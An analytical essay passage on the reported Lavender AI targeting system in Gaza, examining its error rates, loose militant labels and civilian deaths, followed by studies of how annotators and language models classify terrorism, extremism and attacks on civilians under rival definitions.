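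In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research paper on Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak also describe positive-unlabelled learning and a movable threshold, drawing at least partly on the earlier journalism. Woodcock adds that the score reflects either membership of a militant group or "closeness" to one, which is a much broader category. Soldiers also describe the army's methods in *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that won a special jury prize at Venice in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage.

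### "Hamas operative" as a label

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers.

This would affect people other than the workers themselves. A rescue worker may call the same colleagues after every air strike and drive towards the smoke at odd hours. A program trained on many such workers as positive examples can learn to treat these habits as signs of membership, even though ambulance drivers and repair crews share them. The source warned that the choice would bring in many people with "a civilian communication profile".

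It is easy to label people too loosely as militants when two bodies of law cover the same organisation. Israel treats the whole of Hamas as a terrorist organisation, so a clerk in one of its ministries and a rocket crew belong to the same banned group, but the law of war distinguishes between them. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. If definitions that broad entered Lavender's training data, its scores would reproduce them.

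B. also said that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined an operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

### Four people under the law of war

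In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF said people may be attacked if they are members of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", or are taking a direct part in hostilities. This rule is broader than the Red Cross test of continuous combat function because it does not explicitly require that a member's job is to fight, but it is much narrower than the loose label.

| | Loose "Hamas operative" label | Red Cross test | Military's stated rule |
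|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter in the military wing | Included | Targetable | Targetable |
| Police officer | Included | Civilian, unless he also has a combat role | Civilian, unless he also belongs to the military wing |
| Civil defence worker | Included | Civilian | Civilian |
| Former fighter | May be included through old records or contacts | Civilian, once he has left for good | The rule does not mention him |

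Any of the four would become targetable while taking a direct part in hostilities.

An army may attack the fighter even while he is asleep at home, so the label matches his legal status. The strike can still be unlawful, because the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and killing one rifleman brings little advantage. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions, but that an army cannot fix an acceptable number for a whole category of targets. The fighter's score cannot show whether a strike is proportionate, because that depends on who else is in the house.

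The police officer is the hardest of the four to classify. Police are normally civilians, but a party to a war can make them part of its armed forces, and some of Gaza's police may also have served in Hamas's military wing. After the war of 2008–09, Israel argued that the police belonged to Hamas's forces. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that they were a civilian law enforcement agency, though it did not rule out that individual officers belonged to armed groups. A ministry payroll record cannot establish whether a particular officer is a civilian.

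The civil defence worker is an easier case, because putting out fires and rescuing people gives him no role in the military wing. If the source is right about the training data, the developers made a mistake under both the Red Cross's standard and the Israeli military's own rule.

A former fighter regains civilian protection when he stops fighting for good, but his phone may still hold his old comrades' numbers. One officer asked whether a man who "was in Hamas in the past" still counted as an operative. Another, called A., said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two" could be bombed. That rule would not distinguish a man on leave from one who had quit. If the evidence leaves doubt about whether a man is a civilian, the law presumes that he is.

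### What the 10 per cent measured

The check that led to Lavender's approval covered only people the program had already selected. The 90 per cent figure, which the officers called accuracy, is therefore the program's precision as the reviewers judged it. It does not measure how many militants the program missed.

A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people means that 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 2,500 and 5,000. In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 false positives is a false positive rate of less than 0.2 per cent.

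+972 Magazine describes the reviewers' standard in two ways. In one passage, the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the 10 per cent were people who did not belong to the military wing. These standards can produce different error rates. Suppose the program marks 1,000 people, of whom 750 belong to a military wing, 150 work only for Hamas's civilian ministries and 100 have no connection. Reviewers who look for any affiliation would report an error rate of 10 per cent, while those who look for military membership would report 25 per cent.

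If the reviewers and the developers share a loose definition of a militant, the reviewers will count a civil defence worker in the sample as a correct identification. A bigger sample would make the 10 per cent figure more precise but no closer to the error rate under the legal definition. The army would have needed reviewers who applied the legal test to each person without seeing the program's label or score to estimate that rate.

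The officers described several kinds of error that would count as errors under either definition. Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said most of its mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Listening for a man's voice would reveal that a phone had passed to a militant's wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

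### A lower threshold

B. said, "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." Commanders were shouting for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a newspaper report that the pressure reached the cabinet. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

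As the threshold falls, civilians make up a growing share of the people marked, and some of these civilians work for Hamas. The figures in this table are invented to show how lowering the threshold affects both error rates.

| Lowest score marked | People marked | Military wing | Other Hamas employees | No connection | Error rate, any affiliation | Error rate, military wing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
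| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 25% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 40% |

Suppose the army draws its sample at a threshold of 80, counts any affiliation as correct, and finds an error rate of 10 per cent. When it later runs short of targets and lowers the threshold to 70, the program marks another 10,000 people, of whom only 3,000 belong to the military wing. Officers who rely on the first sample will believe that nine in ten of the newly marked people are legitimate targets.

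If a threshold reflects how bad each kind of error is, attacking people with a 30 per cent chance of being fighters implies that letting a junior fighter escape is more than twice as bad as mistakenly killing a civilian. This ratio leaves out the families in the house. It would also change from day to day with how quickly the air force had worked through the previous list, even though neither error had become more or less harmful. The officers did not report that anyone repeated the sample at the lower thresholds.

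### Where the failures lie

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides verification into stages and argues that this duty applies at every stage. First, lawyers and commanders decide which kinds of people may be attacked, a step Wolf calls legal qualification. Classification then determines which individuals belong to that group. Finally, the army identifies and locates the person it has chosen. Wolf uses Lavender as an example without accepting that the army used it as reported.

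A.'s rule about uniforms would be a failure of legal qualification, because it treats people who may have left the military wing as lawful targets. Even software that applied the rule perfectly would select civilians.

Classification depends on the choice of features. Wolf separates features that make someone targetable, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies such as a uniform. Hamas's fighters often wore no uniform, so a program had to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten signs in a set has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, although each sign means little by itself.

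War can quickly make such a combination of features less reliable. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south. After that, a recent change of address was little evidence that someone was a militant. An officer also told +972 Magazine that Palestinians in wartime "change phones all the time". If Lavender relied on the features in the commander's book, two of them, changes of address and phone, had lost much of their value within a week of the attack. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm in the first weeks. The sample came about a week after the evacuation order, so it would have revealed a sudden drop in accuracy but not a decline over the following months.

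A strike can miss its target even when the army has classified a man correctly. Officers sometimes bombed a house he had left, without checking in real time that he was inside. The 90 per cent figure does not include these failures. If 90 per cent of the names were right, and the army found the right man 90 per cent of the time, about 81 in 100 strikes would hit a person who belonged on the list.

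The civil defence workers in the training data do not fit neatly into any of these stages. The lawyers may have approved attacks only on the military wing, as the stated rule requires. Whoever assembled the training examples then included a wider group, and the program learned from those examples without access to what the lawyers had written. A lawyer who reviewed the written category would have found nothing wrong with it. Finding the problem would have required checking what each person in the training examples did.

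### Could such a tool make targeting more careful?

Wolf sees no inherent reason why a system that uses AI must wrongly mark more civilians than people working alone. Software can bring up a document that clears a man when an analyst has missed it. The IDF argues that Lavender reduces mistakes in this way, by giving analysts fuller and more recent information. B. preferred a statistical mechanism to "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". An army can also test a program on a sample before using it, but it seldom measures how often its own officers are wrong.

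Israeli lawyers have also asked critics to judge the whole targeting process. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran describe other systems, such as Fire Weaver, which chooses the best-placed weapon for a target partly to reduce harm to bystanders. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, says that a trained analyst must always make the identification and that commanders keep the final decision, but it concedes that producing targets so rapidly may fall short of the duty to take precautions.

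These are good arguments for a tool that directs an analyst to the evidence, but they do little to defend the practice the officers described, in which the analyst did not look at it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* argues that such tools increasingly help select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. RUSI's analyst accepted that AI could refine targeting but concluded that Israel had used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

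How much checking the law demands depends on what is feasible, and Wolf allows armies to consider the military disadvantage of checking. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts about five weeks, working ten hours a day. One officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, and five weeks is a serious delay for an army in the first month of a war. But the alternative was leaving some 3,700 people wrongly marked, many of them with families at home. The army could also have marked fewer people. Since most of the targets were junior and not about to attack anyone, the delay would have been easier to justify than the strikes.

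### The army's own count of dead fighters

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with The Guardian, disclosed figures from a classified Israeli database separate from Lavender. It listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. By May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of the listed people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead.

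Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If all 8,900 named fighters were among them, fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead and everyone else 83 per cent. Counting only the fighters whose deaths were certain raises everyone else's share to 86 per cent.

The calculation counts everyone not on the list as a civilian. This is the opposite of the American practice of presuming that unidentified men were militants, and it can overstate the civilian share. The intelligence sources said that the database left out fighters whom the army had killed but could not name, and people who fought without formally joining either group. It also left out Hamas politicians, whom Israel considers legitimate targets, though +972 regards attacking them as unlawful. But the ministry's total probably missed many deaths, and adding these could raise the civilian share.

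The database would have to be missing a great many dead fighters to overturn the basic finding. For fighters to make up half of the 53,000 dead, the army would have had to kill 17,600 more of them than the database recorded. Even the highest public claim, 23,000 militants killed, would leave civilians at 57 per cent of the dead. The higher claims may also be unreliable, because before the army adopted the database, it relied heavily on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. An intelligence source said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although an officer testified that all but two had been unarmed.

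In its first statement to the reporters, the military did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it called them incorrect, without explaining why or giving other figures. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported a higher civilian share for the months after March 2025, based on separate data from the conflict monitor ACLED. In January 2026, according to Ben Daniel, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000 deaths, after routinely disputing the ministry's figures during the fighting. That weakens the objection that the ministry had inflated the total, but it does not show how many of the dead were fighters.

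The 83 per cent figure covers shelling, ground fighting and strikes on buildings as well as attacks on people Lavender had marked, so it does not measure the program's error rate. Even a perfect classifier could produce a high civilian share. If every marked man is a fighter and each strike on a home kills him and ten civilian relatives, 91 per cent of the dead will be civilians. Ben Daniel argues that approving strikes one at a time hides this result, since each strike may look defensible on paper while the total keeps growing.

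The army could test Lavender better than it did with its first sample by matching the 37,000 people marked in 2023 against the 47,653 names in the later database. The matches would give an estimate of the program's precision and of how many members it missed, although the captured records may also include former members. Counting people who worked only as police officers or rescuers separately would show how much the loose label had added to the total. The military has not published such a comparison.

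## Language models and annotators applying rival definitions

The team that trained Lavender reportedly counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and the program learned from those labels regardless of what the army's lawyers had written. Outsiders can't repeat that work because the data are secret. But in published experiments, people and language models have sorted attacks, posts and documents, and the results show how much the answers depend on who sorts them and how the definition is worded.

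### What the public calls terrorism

In June 2015 Dylann Roof killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, and told investigators that he had wanted to start a race war. FBI director James Comey said the shooting was not terrorism because he did not see it as a political act, but politicians of both parties disagreed.

Disputes like this led two political scientists, Huff and Kertzer (2018), to test in *How the Public Defines Terrorism* which features of an attack make Americans call it terrorism. They showed 1,400 adults a series of invented incidents and asked whether each was terrorism (summarized in Huff and Kertzer 2017). A computer randomly chose the details, including the tactic, casualties, target, attacker's identity and motive. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the answers.

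The tactic mattered more than the death toll. People were more likely to label a bombing that hurt nobody as terrorism than a shooting that killed two. They were much more likely to use the label when the attacker wanted to change government policy or overthrow a government, and least likely when the motive was a personal dispute. Whether the target was civilian or military made no clear difference.

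Huff and Kertzer then used the answers to predict how Americans would judge an attack like the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, depending on how the news described the gunman.

| Description of the gunman | Predicted chance that a person calls it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Motivated by policy goals | 66% |
| Motivated by policy goals, and Muslim | 73% |

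The jump from 48 to 66 per cent is reasonable, because most legal definitions include a motive. The attacker's religion adds another seven points, though none of the definitions discussed here includes it. If a developer hired members of the public to label attacks and kept the majority answer, whether the same shooting was recorded as terrorism would depend on which news story the annotators had read. The labels would also largely fail to reflect the difference between attacking soldiers and attacking civilians, on which the law of war and Ben Saul's model definition both depend.

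Annotators in another country would associate terrorism with different groups. *Public Perceptions of What Qualifies as Terrorism Across Similar Countries* (Skiple, Sohlberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in Norway, Sweden and Iceland. People in all three countries applied the word "terrorism" most readily to right-wing extremists, whereas Americans applied it most readily to Muslims. National experience doesn't explain this pattern well. A far-right attacker killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, but an Islamic State supporter carried out the deadliest recent attack in Sweden, and Iceland has had none. National experience may explain why Norwegians were more willing than Swedes and Icelanders to call violence of any kind terrorism.

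### Annotators who disagree

Training and guidelines should make annotators more consistent than the public, but annotators still disagree. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes COUNTER, a collection of mostly jihadist or far-right posts, with about 2,650 each in English and French and 2,500 in Arabic. A contractor with experience of such material first labelled every post under fixed guidelines. The contractor rated each post's level of radicalisation, from neutral to a call for action against others, and how strongly it called for action, on a five-level scale.

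Two linguists then relabelled the French posts and a large sample of the English ones. The researchers gave them looser instructions to bring out differences in judgement that strict guidelines would suppress.

To measure agreement, the researchers used kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement annotators would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

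Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In French, kappa was 0.50 for radicalisation and 0.43 for calls to action. In English, it was 0.26 and 0.13. If chance alone would make annotators agree on half the posts, a kappa of 0.13 means that they agreed on 56.5 per cent. If nearly all the posts were of one kind and chance agreement was 90 per cent, the same kappa would mean agreement on 91.3 per cent. Because kappa measures agreement beyond chance, annotators can agree often on easy posts and still have a low kappa.

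The linguists were native French speakers, which may have made the English posts harder for them to classify. They also found those posts much cruder and more violent in tone. But on 300 posts that a language model had written, their kappa scores in English were 0.51 and 0.40, almost as high as in French. Poor English is so unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement, although the artificial posts sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, which probably made them easier to classify.

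The disagreement affects what a test score means. For the French posts, Riabi and colleagues trained models on different versions of the labels for calls to action and tested each model against three sets of answers: the contractor's labels, the most frequent of the three available labels for each post, and labels from MACE, a program that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. The scores combine precision and recall for each of the five levels and average the results, with 100 as a perfect score.

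| Labels used for training | Tested on contractor's labels | Tested on MACE labels | Tested on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 65.65 | 50.25 | 52.57 |
| MACE | 53.21 | 57.92 | 57.63 |
| Majority | 53.53 | 55.59 | 56.73 |
| All three labels, as separate examples | 56.46 | 56.02 | 56.91 |
| One predictor per annotator, then a vote | 58.31 | 55.12 | 56.96 |

The model trained on the contractor's labels scores between 13 and 15 points lower when tested against other labels, even though its predictions are the same in all three columns. A company that bought the contractor's dataset and tested its model on the contractor's labels would see only the score of 65.65.

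MACE infers reliability from the agreement among annotators' answers, without reference to correct labels, so the lower scores don't prove that the contractor was wrong. With only three annotators, one who applies the definition correctly can look unreliable if the other two share a misunderstanding.

### Three colleagues and 839 quotations

Many developers combine the labels at the start and publish nothing about the disagreement. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), from the British defence company QinetiQ, is a small example. The team collected 839 quotations from 48 people, including terrorists, extremists, politicians and Islamic campaigners against violence. Three team members sorted the quotations into centrist, extremist and terrorist without discussing them or knowing who had said what. The researchers then combined the three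 ratings into one label for each quotation, which produced 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist quotations, but reported no measure of agreement between the raters.

The precautions were sensible, but the definitions describe people, and the raters had to apply them to anonymous sentences. An extremist was someone who vocally opposed fundamental values including democracy, and a terrorist was a criminal with an ideological motive who was willing to harm civilians. By the study's own figures, only about a quarter of the terrorists' statements were labeled terrorist, and more than a fifth were labeled centrist.

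A classifier trained on the labels detected 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations. It also correctly identified 95 per cent of the 811 other quotations as non-terrorist, but the remaining 5 per cent were about 41 false positives, compared with about 27 correct detections. Precision was therefore about 40 per cent, even though the collection had a far higher proportion of terrorists than any ordinary population. When the classifier had to choose among all three categories, it labelled 43 per cent of the extremist quotations as terrorist.

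These percentages measure how well the classifier reproduced the combined opinion of three colleagues. If two of them had thought a quotation extremist and the third had thought it terrorist, the final label would not record the disagreement, and the classifier would be marked wrong for giving the third colleague's answer. This is more serious because the researchers want to follow a person's statements over time and alert analysts when that person seems likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism.

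### One collection, three definitions of extremism

A language model can take its definition from instructions rather than from labelled examples, so researchers can change the definition and keep everything else the same. Nikolaev and Mattheis (*Beyond the pale*, 2026) did this with extremism, a broader and even less settled category than terrorism. They took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, a public collection of English text for training language models, and gave each to four models with a definition and an instruction to answer yes or no.

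The British government defines extremism as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, undermine liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either. The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid defines it by a long list of traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use any means. J. M. Berger, a writer on extremism, defines it as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. In a fourth run, the models had to classify documents by whether they met any of the three definitions.

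| Model | British definition | Schmid | Berger | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 195 | 205 | 301 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 | 329 | 367 | 526 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 | 680 | 373 | 986 |
| Llama 3.3 | 587 | 1,058 | 1,356 | 1,262 |

The choice of model changed the counts more than the choice of definition did. Under the British wording, Llama flagged three times as many documents as Gemma. Within any one model, switching definitions changed the count by a factor of at most 2.3.

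Llama also did not apply the definitions consistently. It classified 1,356 documents as meeting Berger's definition but only 1,262 as meeting at least one of the three definitions, which include Berger's. The other models' totals did not have this problem, but their answers were not fully consistent either. Of the 301 documents that Gemma flagged under Berger's definition, it classified 69 as meeting none of the three in the fourth run.

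Gemma flagged mostly the same documents under the British and Schmid definitions. It flagged 195 under the British definition, 205 under Schmid's, and 154 under both. Nikolaev and Mattheis then had another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck the flagged documents. Of those that passed, 150 had been flagged under the British definition, 157 under Schmid's, and 135 under both. GPT-4o mini checked only whether a document met any of the three definitions, so the recheck could not confirm that the document met the definition it had been flagged under.

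This result is less reassuring for legal categories than it looks. Most extremist documents in a random sample of the web, such as a rant calling for violence against a minority, probably meet any reasonable definition. Rival definitions of terrorism differ over particular cases, such as the insurgent attacks on soldiers in Mohammed Gul's videos. Two definitions could produce the same labels for 95 per cent of a random sample and still produce opposite labels for every such video.

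Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

| Expert's judgement | British | Schmid | Berger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| News reports | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
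| Unclear without local context | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem mainstream | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mattheis judged only a third of the documents extremist, although two models had flagged each one. The hate speech found under Berger's definition suggests that the wording had some effect, since that definition concerns hostility between groups. But each column had only ten documents, so the difference between five and two could easily be chance. Mattheis also used her own criteria, such as known extremist narratives and conspiracy theories, so she was judging the models against a fourth definition, and a document that met Berger's definition exactly could still count as a mistake.

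Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed jihadist material to comply with rules built on designation lists, which concentrate on jihadist groups, or that the websites behind this collection contained little of it. The sample doesn't show which explanation is correct. It was also small and entirely in English. If one in 20 of the flagged documents were jihadist, a random sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

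### Battles and attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested language models on a distinction closer to combatant status. ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, separates battles between armed groups from violence against civilians. The researchers used four small general-purpose models and two models they had trained on more than 80,000 African events from ACLED. They gave the models 1,000 short descriptions of events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon and compared the answers with ACLED's labels.

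| Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians (of 339) | Violence against civilians labelled as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 62 (18.3%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 35 (10.3%) | 0 |
| Mistral | 16 (4.7%) | 6 (1.7%) |
| OLMo 2 | 14 (4.1%) | 6 (1.7%) |
| AfroConfliBERT (trained on ACLED) | 2 (0.6%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (trained on ACLED) | 1 (0.3%) | 3 (0.8%) |

Gemma's errors were all false alarms, in which it labeled other events as attacks on civilians. A human rights group might accept these errors because they do less harm to its work than missed massacres. An army that used the same model to review its own operations would overcount its attacks on civilians.

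Muki and Owolabi treat battles as legitimate and violence against civilians as illegitimate, but ACLED's labels don't establish either. An army can break the law of war in a battle, for instance by shelling a village without regard for the people in it, and some civilians can be lawful targets. The models learned or guessed ACLED's categories, so a lawyer would still have to judge whether each attack was lawful.

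The study also reports that models are less likely to attribute violence against civilians to state forces than to other armed groups "in identical tactical contexts". In Nigeria the gap reached 36 percentage points for Llama. But this figure compares different real events, in which the two kinds of force may have acted differently. AfroConfliBERT matched ACLED's label for 97 per cent of the Nigerian events and still had a gap of 31 points. With 500 events for each kind of force, its 28 or so errors could account for at most six of those points, so at least 25 must come from ACLED's own labels.

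Comparing only events that ACLED records as violence against civilians gives firmer evidence. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised such violence 22.5 points less often when state forces had committed it, and OLMo 12.5 points less often. Llama showed no difference there, and in Cameroon OLMo was better at recognising violence by the state. The study shows bias in favour of the state in some models and countries, but does not support a general rule that language models under-recognise state violence.

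The researchers came closest to comparing identical contexts when they replaced one actor with another in the descriptions. In Cameroon, this changed between 11 and 13 per cent of the general-purpose models' labels, no more than one would expect from trivial edits such as changing Monday to Tuesday. Loaded phrases had more effect. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" changed about a fifth of the labels, compared with 4 per cent for trivial edits. The two categories differ in whether the victims were armed, which neither phrase establishes. The study's most striking figure, a 67 per cent change after adding "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six trials.

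Training on ACLED's labels made the models much more accurate and much harder to sway with such phrases, but it also made them adopt ACLED's view of borderline cases. The general-purpose models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a large model.

For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios involving possible international crimes, then swapped the countries in each while keeping the other facts fixed. In one scenario, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the swapped version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian. The researchers asked seven models to classify the act in law, rate its severity, and argue for each side. Another model then scored the difference between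 the paired answers from 0 to 15.

All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional countries or peaceful neighbours, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Swapping the countries produced an average difference of 3.78 points, but much of this had nothing to do with politics, because rewording the opening line without changing the countries produced a difference of 2.54. The swap itself added only 1.24 points. Some models also rejected one version of the facts. The smaller of two Qwen models did this in 22 per cent of the pairs involving rival countries, perhaps because one version seemed less plausible.

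Legal classification was the most uneven task for three of the seven models. The score includes tone, emphasis and blame as well as the legal conclusion, so a high score doesn't mean the model labeled one bombing a war crime and the other lawful. Still, anyone using such a model to review air strike reports would have reason to hide the countries' names first.

### Giving the model a written policy

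Some companies now moderate content with models that take a written policy as input. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language and sends them to the model with each post, and the model returns a decision, sometimes with reasons. OpenAI released open-weight models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Nikolaev and Mattheis used general-purpose models in much the same way by putting a definition of extremism in the instructions.

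A language model that applies a written policy is easier to update than a conventionally trained classifier when a definition changes. When the United States revoked the terrorist designation of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in July 2025, a platform with a conventional classifier would have had to find the old examples involving the group, decide which were still violations, relabel them and retrain the model. A platform using a written policy could have deleted a line the same day. The policy can also include exceptions for news reporting or satire without thousands of examples of each.

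A written definition is also easier to inspect than thousands of labels, but reading it doesn't show a lawyer how the model will interpret terms such as "intolerance" or "hostile action". That interpretation comes from the model's earlier training, which is how one model could flag three times as many documents as another under the same British definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect that Qwen 2.5 relied on a stable but opaque concept of extremism that did not quite match any of the definitions it received.

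With trained labels, the definition of a category changes when someone relabels the data, but with a language model it can change because a supplier released a new version. Under the British definition, Qwen 2.5 flagged 519 documents and the smaller, newer Qwen 3.5 flagged 315. A platform that switched from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.5 would enforce a noticeably narrower rule without changing its written policy.

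Asking the model to explain its labels is only a partial safeguard. When an added phrase changed one of Llama's labels in the West African study, the explanation nearly always changed too, but the new explanation mentioned the phrase in only 18 per cent of cases. A moderator would usually read a plausible explanation that omitted the phrase responsible for the change.

Examples in the instructions can narrow a model's interpretation of a category, but not reliably. In the Cameroon data, Gemma mislabelled 62 battles as violence against civilians when given no examples, 22 when given three and 34 when given five. OLMo mislabelled 14, 11 and 38 respectively. An operator who added two more examples to clarify a policy could make its enforcement worse, and would find out only by testing.

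Measuring whether a model follows a policy still requires annotators to label a set of posts under that policy, and COUNTER shows how much the score can depend on who labels them. But the policy method needs far fewer labels, perhaps several hundred for a test, where training might take many thousands. A platform could afford to have lawyers label those few hundred carefully and to repeat the test whenever the policy or the model changes, which is a good argument for the method if the platform actually does so.

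### Keeping the disagreement

If annotators differ for good reasons, reducing their answers to one label discards information. The last two rows of the French results are for models that keep this information. One was trained on every annotator's label as a separate example, and the other learned to predict each annotator's label separately before taking a vote. Both scored between 55 and 59 on all three answer sheets. This was well below the 65.65 that the contractor's model achieved on the contractor's labels, but neither model's score dropped as sharply as that model's did on the other two sheets.

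Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, develops the idea of predicting each annotator's judgement. The operator chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts how annotators of those kinds would vote on a new post. Suppose 80 per cent of one group would call a song about a dead fighter glorification, but only 30 per cent of another. A jury of nine from the first group and three from the second would give an expected vote of 67.5 per cent for removal. A jury of three from the first and nine from the second would give 42.5 per cent, and the song would probably stay up.

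Unlike a majority vote among whoever happened to be hired, the method requires an operator to state whose judgement counts, but it gives no reason for choosing one jury over the other. Proportional representation seems fair for a question such as whether a joke is offensive, because the rule is largely about people's reactions. But whether a man belongs to an armed group doesn't depend on how the public feels about him. Proportional representation is dangerous here because a jury that reproduced the views of Huff and Kertzer's respondents would give weight to an attacker's religion.

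The share of annotators who label a post terrorist is also different from the probability in the rule for setting thresholds. If six in ten choose that label, it doesn't mean the post has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the law's definition, because the annotators may read the definition differently.

For legal categories, it makes more sense to keep a separate set of labels for each competing definition. Annotators would apply the British statute as strictly as they could for one set, and Saul's definition for another. A post like Gul's could then be labelled terrorist in one set and not in the other without either label being a mistake. Disagreement within a set would still be useful because it would point to careless labelling, missing context or unclear wording. The looser annotation style used by Riabi and colleagues could help at the start to find where people read a rule differently,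 before lawyers settle its meaning.

Labelling posts under several definitions costs more, since each definition needs its own trained annotators. The platform must still either delete a post or leave it up, so someone has to choose which set of labels governs that decision. The other sets can still affect how the post is handled. A platform might automatically remove a post that is terrorist under every definition, but refer one that is terrorist only under the broadest to a person who knows the language and the conflict. If careful annotators still disagree under the governing definition, the operator needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the sensible rule depends on the penalty. Leaving a doubtful song online for a day while a moderator reviews it does little harm, but deporting its singer because annotators voted seven to five would be very hard to defend.
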